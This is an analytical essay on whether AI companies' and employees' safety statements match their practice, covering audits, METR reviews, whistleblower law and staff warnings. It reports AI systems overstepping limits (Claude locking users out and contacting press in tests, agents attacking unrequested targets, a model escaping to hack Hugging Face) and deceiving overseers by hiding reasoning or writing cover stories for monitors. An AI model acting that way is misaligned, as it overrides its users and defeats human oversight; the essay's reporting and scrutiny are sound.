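When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Sam Bowman, who studies the safety of its models, described some test results on X. He wrote that if Claude thought a user was doing something "egregiously immoral", such as faking data in a drug trial, it would use command-line tools to contact the press or regulators, or try to lock the user out of the system. Many readers concluded that Anthropic had built a product that would report its customers.

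Bowman deleted the post, saying that people were taking it out of context. He added that the behavior was not a new feature and was "not possible in normal usage". It had happened in tests where researchers gave the model unusually free access to tools and very unusual instructions.

Anthropic had already published those conditions in the system card. When the model faced serious wrongdoing by a user, had access to a command line, and received an instruction such as "take initiative", it would frequently take very bold action, including locking users out or emailing journalists and the police. Anthropic added that earlier models had also done this, though less readily, and advised customers to be careful with such instructions in situations that might look ethically questionable.

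Bowman's first post was therefore too broad, but his correction probably went too far the other way. Customers do give AI agents command-line access and tell them to act on their own initiative, and Anthropic would have had no reason to warn customers about something that couldn't happen in normal use. A customer deciding how to set up Claude would have done best to read the system card.

Still, far fewer people would have noticed the finding if Bowman's post hadn't put it in a sentence, because the card was a long technical document. Within weeks, an independent developer, Theo Browne, published a test in which models from several companies also reported wrongdoing. Staff at AI companies may have learned a less useful lesson from the episode, that a frank post about an odd result can lead to a week of bad publicity.

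### A former employee who disputed the company's history

In March 2025 Miles Brundage, a former employee, accused OpenAI of getting its own history wrong. He had led policy research there and been closely involved in the 2019 release of GPT-2, an early language model. OpenAI had at first withheld the full model because it feared misuse.

In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI said it had once expected human-level AI to arrive in a sudden leap, a view it no longer held. On that view, developers could prepare only by treating weak systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", and OpenAI wrote that it had taken this approach with GPT-2. It now expected steady progress and preferred to release models, watch how people used them and improve its safeguards.

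Nolan reports that Brundage praised most of the document but rejected this passage. He said that OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages and shared lessons at each stage, which was "100% consistent" with the approach it now presented as new. He said that none of the caution had rested on expecting a sudden leap. He feared that OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof under which anyone worried about a model would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before the company would act.

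The record from 2019 mostly supports Brundage. In February, OpenAI said it was withholding the full GPT-2 model because of malicious uses such as misleading news articles and impersonation. It published a much smaller version immediately, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. But the process was less planned than Brundage's description suggests, because OpenAI adopted staged release only in May. It had also called its original decision an experiment. It wasn't sure that withholding GPT-2 was right, but thought that AI researchers would eventually need rules about what to publish. That sounds a little like practising for more dangerous systems, but it doesn't sound like a belief in a sudden leap.

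OpenAI didn't respond to Fortune's request for comment. Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance institute at Oxford, said the document gave the impression that the company was offering "potential future justifications" for departing from its past standards. If he is right, the dispute also concerns the company's future conduct, because outsiders can use a company's official explanation of its past caution to infer when it expects to be cautious again.

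Brundage's evidence was useful partly because outsiders could compare it with what OpenAI had published at the time. They can't check his claim about motives in the same way. He took part in the discussions, but colleagues who agreed to the decision may have had different reasons.

### Chief executives ahead of their companies' policies

In September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that many people read as a promise to slow down. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had behaved like a devoted collective, attacking targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

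He proposed three steps. First, developers would give outside evaluators continuing access to their work, similar to employees' access. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, governments would seek a global arrangement that included authoritarian states. He wrote that Anthropic was committing to the first step immediately, whatever others did. It made no such commitment to the other two. He also noted that pacing "does not mean halting model training".

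Mowshowitz reads the S-1, the share prospectus that Anthropic filed six weeks later, as making the same distinction between the evaluators and the rest. Readers who thought Anthropic had retreated had probably missed how little Amodei promised in September.

The essay and the S-1 are harder to reconcile on AI that improves itself. Amodei wrote in the essay that this process must be "pursued very carefully, if at all". Mowshowitz describes it as the core of the business plan in the S-1, and says Anthropic claims there that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed. Risk warnings in a prospectus are weak evidence of what a company will do, but this one shows a strong commercial reason to keep going, which someone who read only the essay would underestimate.

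In *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) examines who could enforce a delay to a model's release. According to the S-1, Anthropic decides case by case whether to release a model, and may delay it, restrict access or keep it from general use. Sharma calls Anthropic's safeguards substantive but asks what would happen if management, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust disagreed. He suggests that, before approving a launch, boards work out how a 90-day delay would affect their company's cash, customers and pay. In its first RSP, Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, but it dropped that promise from later versions.

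Outside shareholders could do little about such a disagreement. Sharma notes that to enforce the trust agreement, they would need at least 10% of a defined group of voting shares, held for a year and throughout the lawsuit. Suing over Anthropic's public purpose requires a far smaller stake, $2 million.

Amodei's defenders can point to what Anthropic has done. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei said in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model for four months for safety reasons. In November he reported that the company had begun working with embedded evaluators, and he announced further voluntary steps that he hoped to "formalize over time". The one unconditional promise in the September essay, which was also the most specific, therefore predicted the company's behaviour well, at least for the first two months.

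Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that even a sincere chief executive is the wrong person to set the pace. Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow, and it was preparing to sell shares. Amodei would answer that he asked for government involvement in the second and third steps. Uncertainty about antitrust law is also a practical obstacle to his proposal. A writer in Lawfare argues that it discourages developers from cooperating on safety, and that the problem is most severe for a coordinated pause. A company's promise to slow down if rivals do the same carries less weight if its lawyers might block the agreement.

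At OpenAI, Altman had begun to talk about pacing earlier. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes him as saying on a podcast after the Hugging Face breach, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development," to give society time to adapt to new capabilities. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, went further. He had signed a petition for pacing and compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction that developers had to coordinate to slow.

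On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made a more detailed proposal. The Next Web reported that they wanted AI developers to agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. As a measure, they suggested how well a model predicts text, an idea from Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist.

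OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework contains no such limit. Its thresholds cover three dangerous areas, and a model could become far better than people at everything else without crossing one. Adopting the proposal would mean adding a new kind of rule. Altman can approve one himself, so an outsider can fairly ask why OpenAI doesn't begin alone. The best answer is that a limit on general ability would hurt a company much more than a limit on, say, help with weapons, and would do little good if its rivals ignored it.

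The choice of measure also needs work. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December with Anthropic's figures and an offer to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. By early December the proposal was less than a week old, so OpenAI had hardly had time to change its framework. If the framework still contains no such limit after several revisions, the proposal will look more like the Business Roundtable's statement than like policy.

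### Why these cases don't give a rate

OpenAI figures in five of the seven disputes, Anthropic in three and Google in one, with two involving both OpenAI and Anthropic. Executives gave accounts unsupported by the documents more often than ordinary employees did. The disputes came to light because they were newsworthy, so these counts are weak evidence of who is more reliable.

Nobody wrote articles about the many times OpenAI researchers described a test correctly, so news coverage can't show how often a company's statements are wrong. Suppose one company makes 1,000 checkable statements about safety and another makes 20, and each gets ten wrong. If journalists report only the errors, they will write ten stories about each company, though the first was wrong 1% of the time and the second 50%.

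Comparing executives with employees has the same problem. Reporters check what Altman says about a military contract within hours, but few people check a junior engineer's post. Bowman's post attracted attention because its claim was alarming, and it was easy to correct because Anthropic had published a system card the same day. A company that publishes few documents and whose staff seldom speak will rarely appear in a list like this one, even if it behaves carelessly.

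The known cases also leave out errors that never come to light, such as false statements about documents that stay secret. Outsiders learned what Altman had signed because someone gave Piper the papers, and they could test his description of the Pentagon agreement because OpenAI released parts of it. The known cases therefore overstate how often statements are wrong in one way and understate it in another, and there is no good way to tell which effect is larger.

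To estimate how often statements and practice diverge, a researcher would have to choose the statements before knowing how they turned out. She could take every promise in a company's framework on a given date, or every factual claim about safety that its senior staff made in one month, and check each one. She would also need a separate category for statements that outsiders couldn't check. OpenAI's 20% pledge would probably belong there, because even after reports from half a dozen insiders, outsiders still don't know how much computing power the company used for alignment.

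## Audits of how far companies keep their official commitments

Auditors can check every promise on a fixed list instead of relying on what journalists find newsworthy. Several groups have audited AI companies' official commitments this way.

### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Among other things, they promised to have people attack their models to find weaknesses, to protect model weights from theft, and to report what their models could and couldn't do. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

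*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turns the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answers them for all 16 companies. A company got a point only if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the question asked, so leaks and press reports didn't count.

Wang and colleagues scored sixteen companies on how far they kept their commitments, and the average was 53.3%. OpenAI came top with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13.3%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where at least ten of the sixteen scored 0%. The average for that category is 17% in the paper's abstract but 22.9% in its results, because Palantir has 0% in the text and 100% in one of the tables.

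Companies scored highest on labelling AI-generated sound and images, but their 92.2% average is inflated. Half of them made no such models and mostly got their points automatically. The other half averaged 83.9%.

Two of the researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 75.6% of the answers before the whole team settled the rest. They call this substantial agreement, but two people answering at random, each saying yes about half the time, would agree on about 50%. Much of the disagreement came from vague wording, since nobody had defined what it takes to "protect children" or "advance privacy". Wang and colleagues scored generously, giving credit for a useful step even if the company's other conduct contradicted it. For example, OpenAI got the point for advancing safety research, although it had dissolved its Superalignment team that year.

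The scores also went out of date quickly. Google got the point for reporting safety tests, but less than three months after the study's cut-off it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card.

Some companies had published their own accounts of how they met the commitments, and Wang and colleagues rejected parts of them. Meta said that publishing material about its models fulfilled its promise to share information about risks. The researchers counted only what a company shared beyond its public disclosures. Meta's reading isn't absurd, but the researchers' seems better because the White House text refers to sharing "among companies and governments".

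### The frameworks promised in Seoul

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. When the deadline came, the Midas Project, a watchdog, compared their work with that promise. It found that most had fallen short on at least part of it, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, according to the press release *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (Journal of Cyber Policy, 2025).

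METR, the nonprofit that helped develop the idea of such frameworks, keeps a simpler record, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which listed twelve published frameworks in December 2025. Ten came from the original sixteen signatories and two from Magic and Nvidia. That leaves six original signatories without one, including IBM, Samsung and Mistral. The British government added signatories to *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) after the summit, so the share of companies that kept the promise depends partly on which list an auditor uses.

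Meta and xAI are on METR's list even though the Midas Project marked them down, because METR recorded whether a framework existed, while the Midas Project checked whether it contained what the company had promised. A company could pass both checks and still ignore its framework when it released a model.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the broadest scorecard. It has strong views of its own, and organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause that Altman criticised before the Senate, but it leaves the grading to a panel of outside experts. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, the panel graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas.

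| Area | Indicators | Best grade | Companies with an F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | 10 | B+ | 0 |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | B | 4 |
| Current harms | 9 | B- | 2 |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | B- | 2 |
| Risk assessment | 6 | C+ | 4 |
| Existential safety | 4 | D+ | 6 |

Anthropic came first overall in the 2026 AI Safety Index with a C+ (2.66 on a scale where an A+ is 4.3), followed by OpenAI with a C (2.28) and Google DeepMind with a C (2.01), according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). The letters are a little misleading, because OpenAI was only 0.02 below the 2.3 needed for a C+. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. eWeek points out that the scores don't certify how safely any particular model behaves.

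The index's panel judges companies by its own idea of good practice rather than by whether they keep their promises, so a company that abandons an ambitious promise can still rank far above one that never made any. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the reviewers said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development, but those four companies took the first four places.

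The institute has also used leaders' public statements as evidence. One indicator in its summer 2025 edition covered how openly a company communicates about extreme risks, including what its leaders say about them. This is a reasonable way to measure candour, but an executive can earn credit simply by speaking, so an outsider can't tell from the grade whether the statement was accurate or whether the company acted on it.

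Companies have rarely answered the grades in detail. When the December 2025 edition came out, the institute called their practices "far short of emerging global standards" (The Philadelphia Inquirer's *AI companies’ safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (2025)). Google DeepMind then told Reuters that it would keep improving its safety and governance work as its models advanced, a statement that didn't dispute any particular grade.

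### When silence counts as failure

Most of these audits score what companies disclose. Under the rules of the White House study, for example, a company that promised to protect its model weights gets the point if it does so and publishes the details, but also if it does nothing and falsely claims to protect them. A company that says nothing doesn't get the point, even if it does protect its weights.

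If Palantir's score was 0%, five of the sixteen companies disclosed at least one measure to protect their weights. If those disclosures were true, anywhere from five to sixteen companies could have had such a measure. So the 17% is a fair measure of what the public could confirm, but a poor estimate of how many companies had broken their commitments.

Companies can reasonably object that only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report anything publicly, and that describing their defences in detail may help thieves. Wang and colleagues accept both points, but reply that at least one company had disclosed something on nearly every question, so the others could probably say more without harm. They propose that companies publish a standard report six months after making a commitment.

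The auditors praise Anthropic for a web page that lists its commitments alongside its actions, but they don't treat the page as proof that it kept them. The page, which Anthropic updated in July 2026, describes how the company is "meeting and working towards" its commitments, but rarely specifies which it is already meeting.

A questionnaire can help distinguish a company that answers "no" from one that doesn't answer, though the answers still come from the companies themselves. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five leading companies completed the Future of Life Institute's survey for the first time in 2025.

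A company can also be wrong about its own safeguards. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed that its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests, had an eleven-month gap in their coverage of known chemical and biological weapons. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic hadn't noticed the gap earlier and had to revise its past assessment of the risk. During those eleven months, an auditor who relied on Anthropic's publications would have given it full credit for the safeguard.

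### METR's reviews of Anthropic

An auditor with access to internal documents can catch some of what a scorecard misses. In that August report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It argued that its models probably couldn't do much dangerous work in secret and that the misbehaviour it knew about was unlikely to cause great harm. It also thought severe hidden misalignment very unlikely, and expected its monitoring and other safeguards to limit the damage from most of what remained.

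In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their only source was the internal version of the report, including examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and they call their review relatively lightweight.

Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July. They believed this mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. Their agreement is less reassuring than it sounds, because the main reason for it will no longer hold as the models improve.

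METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. If the methods would probably have produced a rating of "low" even when the risk was higher, the rating is weak evidence that the risk is low. Examples withheld from the public version also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

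Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions. METR says that after feedback from Anthropic it made minor changes to the wording, clarity and some of the methodology, but that none of its conclusions changed. An outsider should trust a review's praise less when the company could have blocked criticism, but this is no reason to discount the criticism that the company let through.

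In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's previous risk report didn't adequately support its claim that the risk from AI automating research was very low. METR had much more access for its November follow-up, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

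This time the public saw less of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster. That is a plausible reason to keep research methods secret, and METR was free to share its main conclusions and describe what was missing. But readers have to take much of the argument on trust. METR also reports that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were quite unsure how to interpret the evidence.

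Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to act as a check on it. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and adds that Anthropic can revoke METR's access at any time.

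METR's critical reviews are evidence that it doesn't simply approve what Anthropic writes, but they don't address the point about authority. Anthropic's new arrangement with METR partly does. According to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), six METR staff have had nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk team since October, and the company can't veto the publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic can still redact material, as the November reviews show.

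### An audit of what individuals say

All the other scorecards that Wang and colleagues list grade companies. There appears to be no comparable audit of statements by individual executives or employees. AI Impacts has collected such statements, but an audit would also need to check how each one turned out.

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts an October 2026 argument about Anthropic's commitment to safety. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, posted nine things that made him doubt that commitment, including the weaker RSP and a letter to Congress, later withdrawn, that blamed a misconfiguration for incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders. Amodei replied with his own list of safety decisions from the same year that involved sacrifices, such as delaying the Mythos model and supporting SB 53, and said that it far outweighed Calvin's. He conceded some mistakes, including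 the handling of the letter, but defended the changes to the RSP as necessary flexibility. Even if both lists are accurate, they don't show outsiders how often Anthropic keeps its commitments, because each man chose his own examples.

An auditor who collected every safety claim from a fixed period would record each claim's exact words, its date, the speaker's job, and whether it was a report, an opinion, a forecast or a promise. She would also save the official policy in force that day, because companies revise their policies, and write down in advance what evidence would show whether the claim was true or the promise was kept.

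In September 2026, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". He set no deadline, but the evaluators can say whether they have the access, so an auditor could mark that part of the promise as under way from October. Amodei also said the evaluators would verify that his company keeps its safety commitments. The auditor would leave that part open until the evaluators had published such a check.

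The auditor would need more verdicts than "kept" and "broken". One would cover promises that a company changed before they applied, as Anthropic did with its pause commitment, which it removed before it ever had to stop. Another would cover promises whose conditions never arose. A third would cover claims that outsiders can't check, so that the audit doesn't treat missing evidence as failure, which is the main fault of the company scorecards. At least two people should judge each statement independently, and the speaker should have a chance to reply.

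The work would be slow. If one company's staff are right 90% of the time and another's 80%, an auditor would need roughly 200 checkable statements from each company to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Hardly any researcher makes that many, so the auditor could compare companies, or executives with engineers, but usually couldn't grade one person. Statements from several employees repeating the same briefing would count as one.

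## Warnings from staff and the companies' replies

In 2026, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI warned, some by name and others anonymously, that their companies were building systems they might not be able to control. Even a perfect audit of what individuals say would miss anything they withhold, so outsiders weighing these warnings need some idea of what the speakers were free to say.

### What keeps staff quiet

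Employees of AI developers generally have to keep technical information secret. A researcher may break her contract by posting an unpublished test result, but usually not by posting that AI might kill everyone. Exit agreements at OpenAI and Anthropic once also forbade criticism. In July 2024, insiders complained that OpenAI's confidentiality terms seemed to make staff ask permission before raising concerns with regulators. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that OpenAI insisted it had never tried to bar such disclosures, and that the company published its whistleblower policy a few months later.

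Staff at a large company normally need permission to talk to journalists or appear on a podcast, and the communications department may ask to edit the recording. A researcher who says something alarming on air probably won't lose her job, but she may not get permission again. Staff can post more freely on X. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes the leading developers' rules on posting as largely freewheeling. An outsider should therefore expect the same researcher to be more guarded on a podcast than on her own account.

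Pay can discourage staff from speaking out or make it easier. Most staff have shares that could lose value if a warning frightens investors or regulators. But Curi notes that the most sought-after researchers have received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and companies can't easily replace them, so they can be rude about their employer at little risk. A junior engineer whose shares haven't vested risks much more, and Transformer points out that OpenAI can dismiss most of its staff at will.

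On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, saying they had broken the "deep level of trust" needed to keep systems safe. Curi took this as a sign that the company's tolerance for dissent was limited. Outsiders can't tell whether this was just an ordinary leak investigation, but colleagues who were thinking of speaking up would have noticed the firings either way.

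### Dean Ball on biting his tongue

Some people hold back for fear of seeming like cranks. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former White House adviser on AI, described this first-hand in *On the Loose*, an essay on his personal site. It is about AI agents that pay for their own computing power and run where no human can switch them off. Ball thinks such agents are inevitable. He admitted that he and many colleagues in AI policy had discussed these expectations frankly in private but used "more abstract, tamer-sounding terms" in public. He thought this was worst in 2024 and 2025, when anyone who acknowledged a serious risk was called a "doomer".

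Ball apologised and wrote that he had stopped censoring himself, partly because he now had a baby son. He said he would try to notice "when I am biting my tongue". Outsiders cannot check whether he does, so his admission that he used to censor himself is more useful to them. If many policy experts were toning down their views in 2024 and 2025, their mild public statements from those years are poor evidence that they were calm, and some of the apparent rise in alarm since then comes from people speaking more openly.

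Ball's own warnings also need some discounting. If uncontrolled agents are inevitable, no company is much to blame for them, which is convenient for someone who works at OpenAI. A reader made this complaint under the essay. But Ball also wrote that banning open models wouldn't solve the problem, and critics usually suspect the big developers of wanting such a ban.

Ball also writes for a blog that OpenAI pays for and hosts on its own website. In the first post, *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Ball (2026) says that the posts give their authors' views and not "OpenAI organizational positions". An outsider can infer that the company is content for people to read these views, but not that it will act on them.

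### Which disclosures SB 53 protects

In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter about the dangers of advanced AI (Burga, 2024, *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public*). They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws gave them little protection, because those laws cover illegal conduct and many of the risks weren't regulated.

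California's SB 53 protects only some of the staff who might raise warnings. Its whistleblower chapter (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) protects "covered employees" of frontier developers, meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a model escaping control and injuring someone. A person who tests models for dangerous abilities almost certainly qualifies, but an engineer who makes training runs faster and hears about a worrying test from a colleague probably doesn't.

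The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information shows one of two things:

- the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or
- the developer has violated the act's rules on frontier AI, for example by ignoring its published framework or making a misleading statement about catastrophic risk.

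Unlike older law, the first ground covers lawful conduct, but the danger must still meet the statute's narrow definition of catastrophic risk.

Under SB 53, the employee may take the information to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list doesn't include journalists, legislators, outside evaluators or the public. The law doesn't forbid her to talk to a reporter, but it won't protect her if she does.

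Within those limits, the protection is fairly strong. A developer may not use a contract or policy to prevent such a report, or punish anyone for making one. If an employee sues, she must show that her report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have done the same thing anyway. A court can order temporary relief while the case continues and make the company pay her legal fees if she wins.

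Employees outside the covered group must rely on California's general whistleblower law. They can safely report that a developer has broken the law, including SB 53, but they don't get the new protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law. The attorney general also runs a hotline, and according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, officials must keep a caller's identity confidential during the first review.

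Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the person who used it monthly updates, and share the reports every quarter with officers and directors, except those a report accuses. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, criticizes the act overall but credits it for requiring companies to provide secure channels and tell employees their rights.

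Companies have their own policies on reporting misconduct. Anthropic's covers suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in AI, notes that the policy is explicitly not a complete whistleblowing policy, and that other kinds of misconduct fall under policies Anthropic hadn't published at the time. AIWI reads the policy as open to outside research partners and evaluators as well as staff. Transformer found that OpenAI's policy was broader but offered few specific protections. The Information reported that OpenAI later updated its policy after Anthropic took similar steps. It also reported that both companies had lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections because they might expose trade secrets, though Anthropic eventually endorsed SB 53.

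These channels are little use to an employee who thinks the rules themselves are too weak. The employee can use them to report that Anthropic broke the RSP, but not to argue that the RSP should still contain a promise to pause.

California exempts employees' protected reports from its public records law, and the attorney general will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027. The law therefore encourages employees to take specific evidence to officials. Because it doesn't protect most of the statements the public hears, employees who speak publicly have good reason to stick to opinions and forecasts.

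### Coxon resigns and Hubinger agrees

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic, after three years of research at OpenAI and Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He warned of systems that could "hack anything" and acquire real power, and said that some people working on AI thought it could threaten human life by the end of the decade. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). None of the posts that Fortune quotes contains an unpublished test result or describes a particular decision.

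Staff at both companies had resigned over safety before, but it was more unusual for colleagues who were staying to agree with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and wrote a 2023 defence of the RSP that critics still quote, wrote, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans." He put the risk at more than 10% within the next decade. He stressed that the risk from current models was low, and that he was worried about superintelligence emerging from AI systems that help build their successors. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on overseeing very capable models, said, speaking only for himself, that the people building AI think it might wipe out humanity, and that they keep going partly because of commercial pressure.

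In City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, a company spokesperson replied that Anthropic had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open that AI would bring "enormous benefits and unprecedented risks". The company pointed to the RSP and to its tests for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. It said its safety work was also why it wanted the industry to adopt a "lawful, verifiable way" to jointly pace the release of powerful models. OpenAI didn't immediately respond to the Associated Press, whose story Fortune carried.

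Anthropic's reply is largely compatible with Coxon's accusation, because a company can have better safeguards than its rivals and still be gambling if nobody's safeguards are good enough. The RSP was the weakest part of Anthropic's defence because, since February, it had required the company to delay a model only in narrow circumstances.

Hubinger's warning was less new than the headlines suggested. Anthropic gave investors a similar warning in its share prospectus the next month, so he wasn't contradicting his employer about the danger. He added a number and publicly supported a colleague who had just called the company irresponsible. His support is more telling because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and companies in that position usually want their staff to say as little as possible.

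OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a similar point in the same week without resigning. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes his view that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. His assessment includes OpenAI, whose monitoring he can see from the inside.

### Researchers put pressure on their employers

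Staff can also change what a company does. Curi, in her report of 2 October, describes researchers who clashed openly with their executives. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill on independent audits in California. Researchers and other employees said they had helped push the company from resisting regulation towards working with legislators.

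OpenAI's spokesperson gave a different explanation. "We have a lot of debate inside OpenAI, and that's a good thing," the spokesperson said, but the company ultimately based its policy positions on what it saw in its own technology and how fast capabilities were advancing. Other people close to the companies told Curi that executives were also adapting to political backlash and hoped to shape laws they now considered inevitable.

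All of these could be true, and Curi's account can't show how much each one mattered. People who campaigned for a change tend to credit their campaign. Still, a source close to the Trump administration, with no reason to flatter the researchers, complained that they had "neutered" OpenAI, though a White House official called the company an incredible partner. If staff have even some of this influence, their views help predict company policy, even though no individual researcher can commit the company to anything. An outsider who noticed the researchers' anger about the political donations would have had an early hint that the money might stop.

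### Models that staff doubt can be released

The most alarming report relied on anonymous sources. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published on 24 November, Mills (2026) cited more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be safely released. These models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some models had hidden their reasoning or written a false "cover story" for the humans who monitor them.

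Some sources thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Several employees feared that executives would choose profits over safety, or thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company's responsibility began in training and covered its own use of models as well as what it released. The spokesperson said that the hardest safety work was still ahead and that Anthropic had been clear that it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us". The company also said it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

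Neither reply denies that the models exist, that they are hard to control or that staff are worried. This is weak confirmation, since companies often decline to discuss internal matters, but they could easily have denied an invented story. Anthropic's point about internal use is also a good one, because a model can escape during testing, before anyone releases it, as OpenAI's did when it broke into Hugging Face.

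Readers can't question unnamed sources or find out what jobs they do. People "familiar with the debates" may include some who heard about a test from a friend, and two dozen people can pass on the same few stories. The article also doesn't give a figure for "many". But later events can support an anonymous report, and six days after this one Anthropic announced its six-week delay. The delay fits the claim that the company was struggling to make its strongest models safe enough. It fits less well with the fear that executives would put profit first, though six weeks isn't strong evidence against that fear.

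METR's October review had already raised doubts about Anthropic's monitoring, but it covered models as of July, so it can't confirm what the sources said about newer ones. METR's staff inside Anthropic are better placed to check those claims, because whether a model hides its reasoning in tests is a question of fact.

### The argument about handing decisions to AI

The next day's story was about beliefs, which are harder to establish. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees had reached a consensus that humanity would hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should, once it was safe. She attributed this to people familiar with internal discussions and linked it to the worldview of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

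Mills had public evidence for Amodei's views. In February he had told an interviewer that people would want to hand "life-critical, safety-critical cases" to AI. He had also argued that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. In a 2024 essay he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. Mills also reported his remark that there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if humans made worse decisions. Anthropic's spokesperson told her that Amodei had often publicly supported keeping humans in control, and that the company trains Claude not to work against human oversight.

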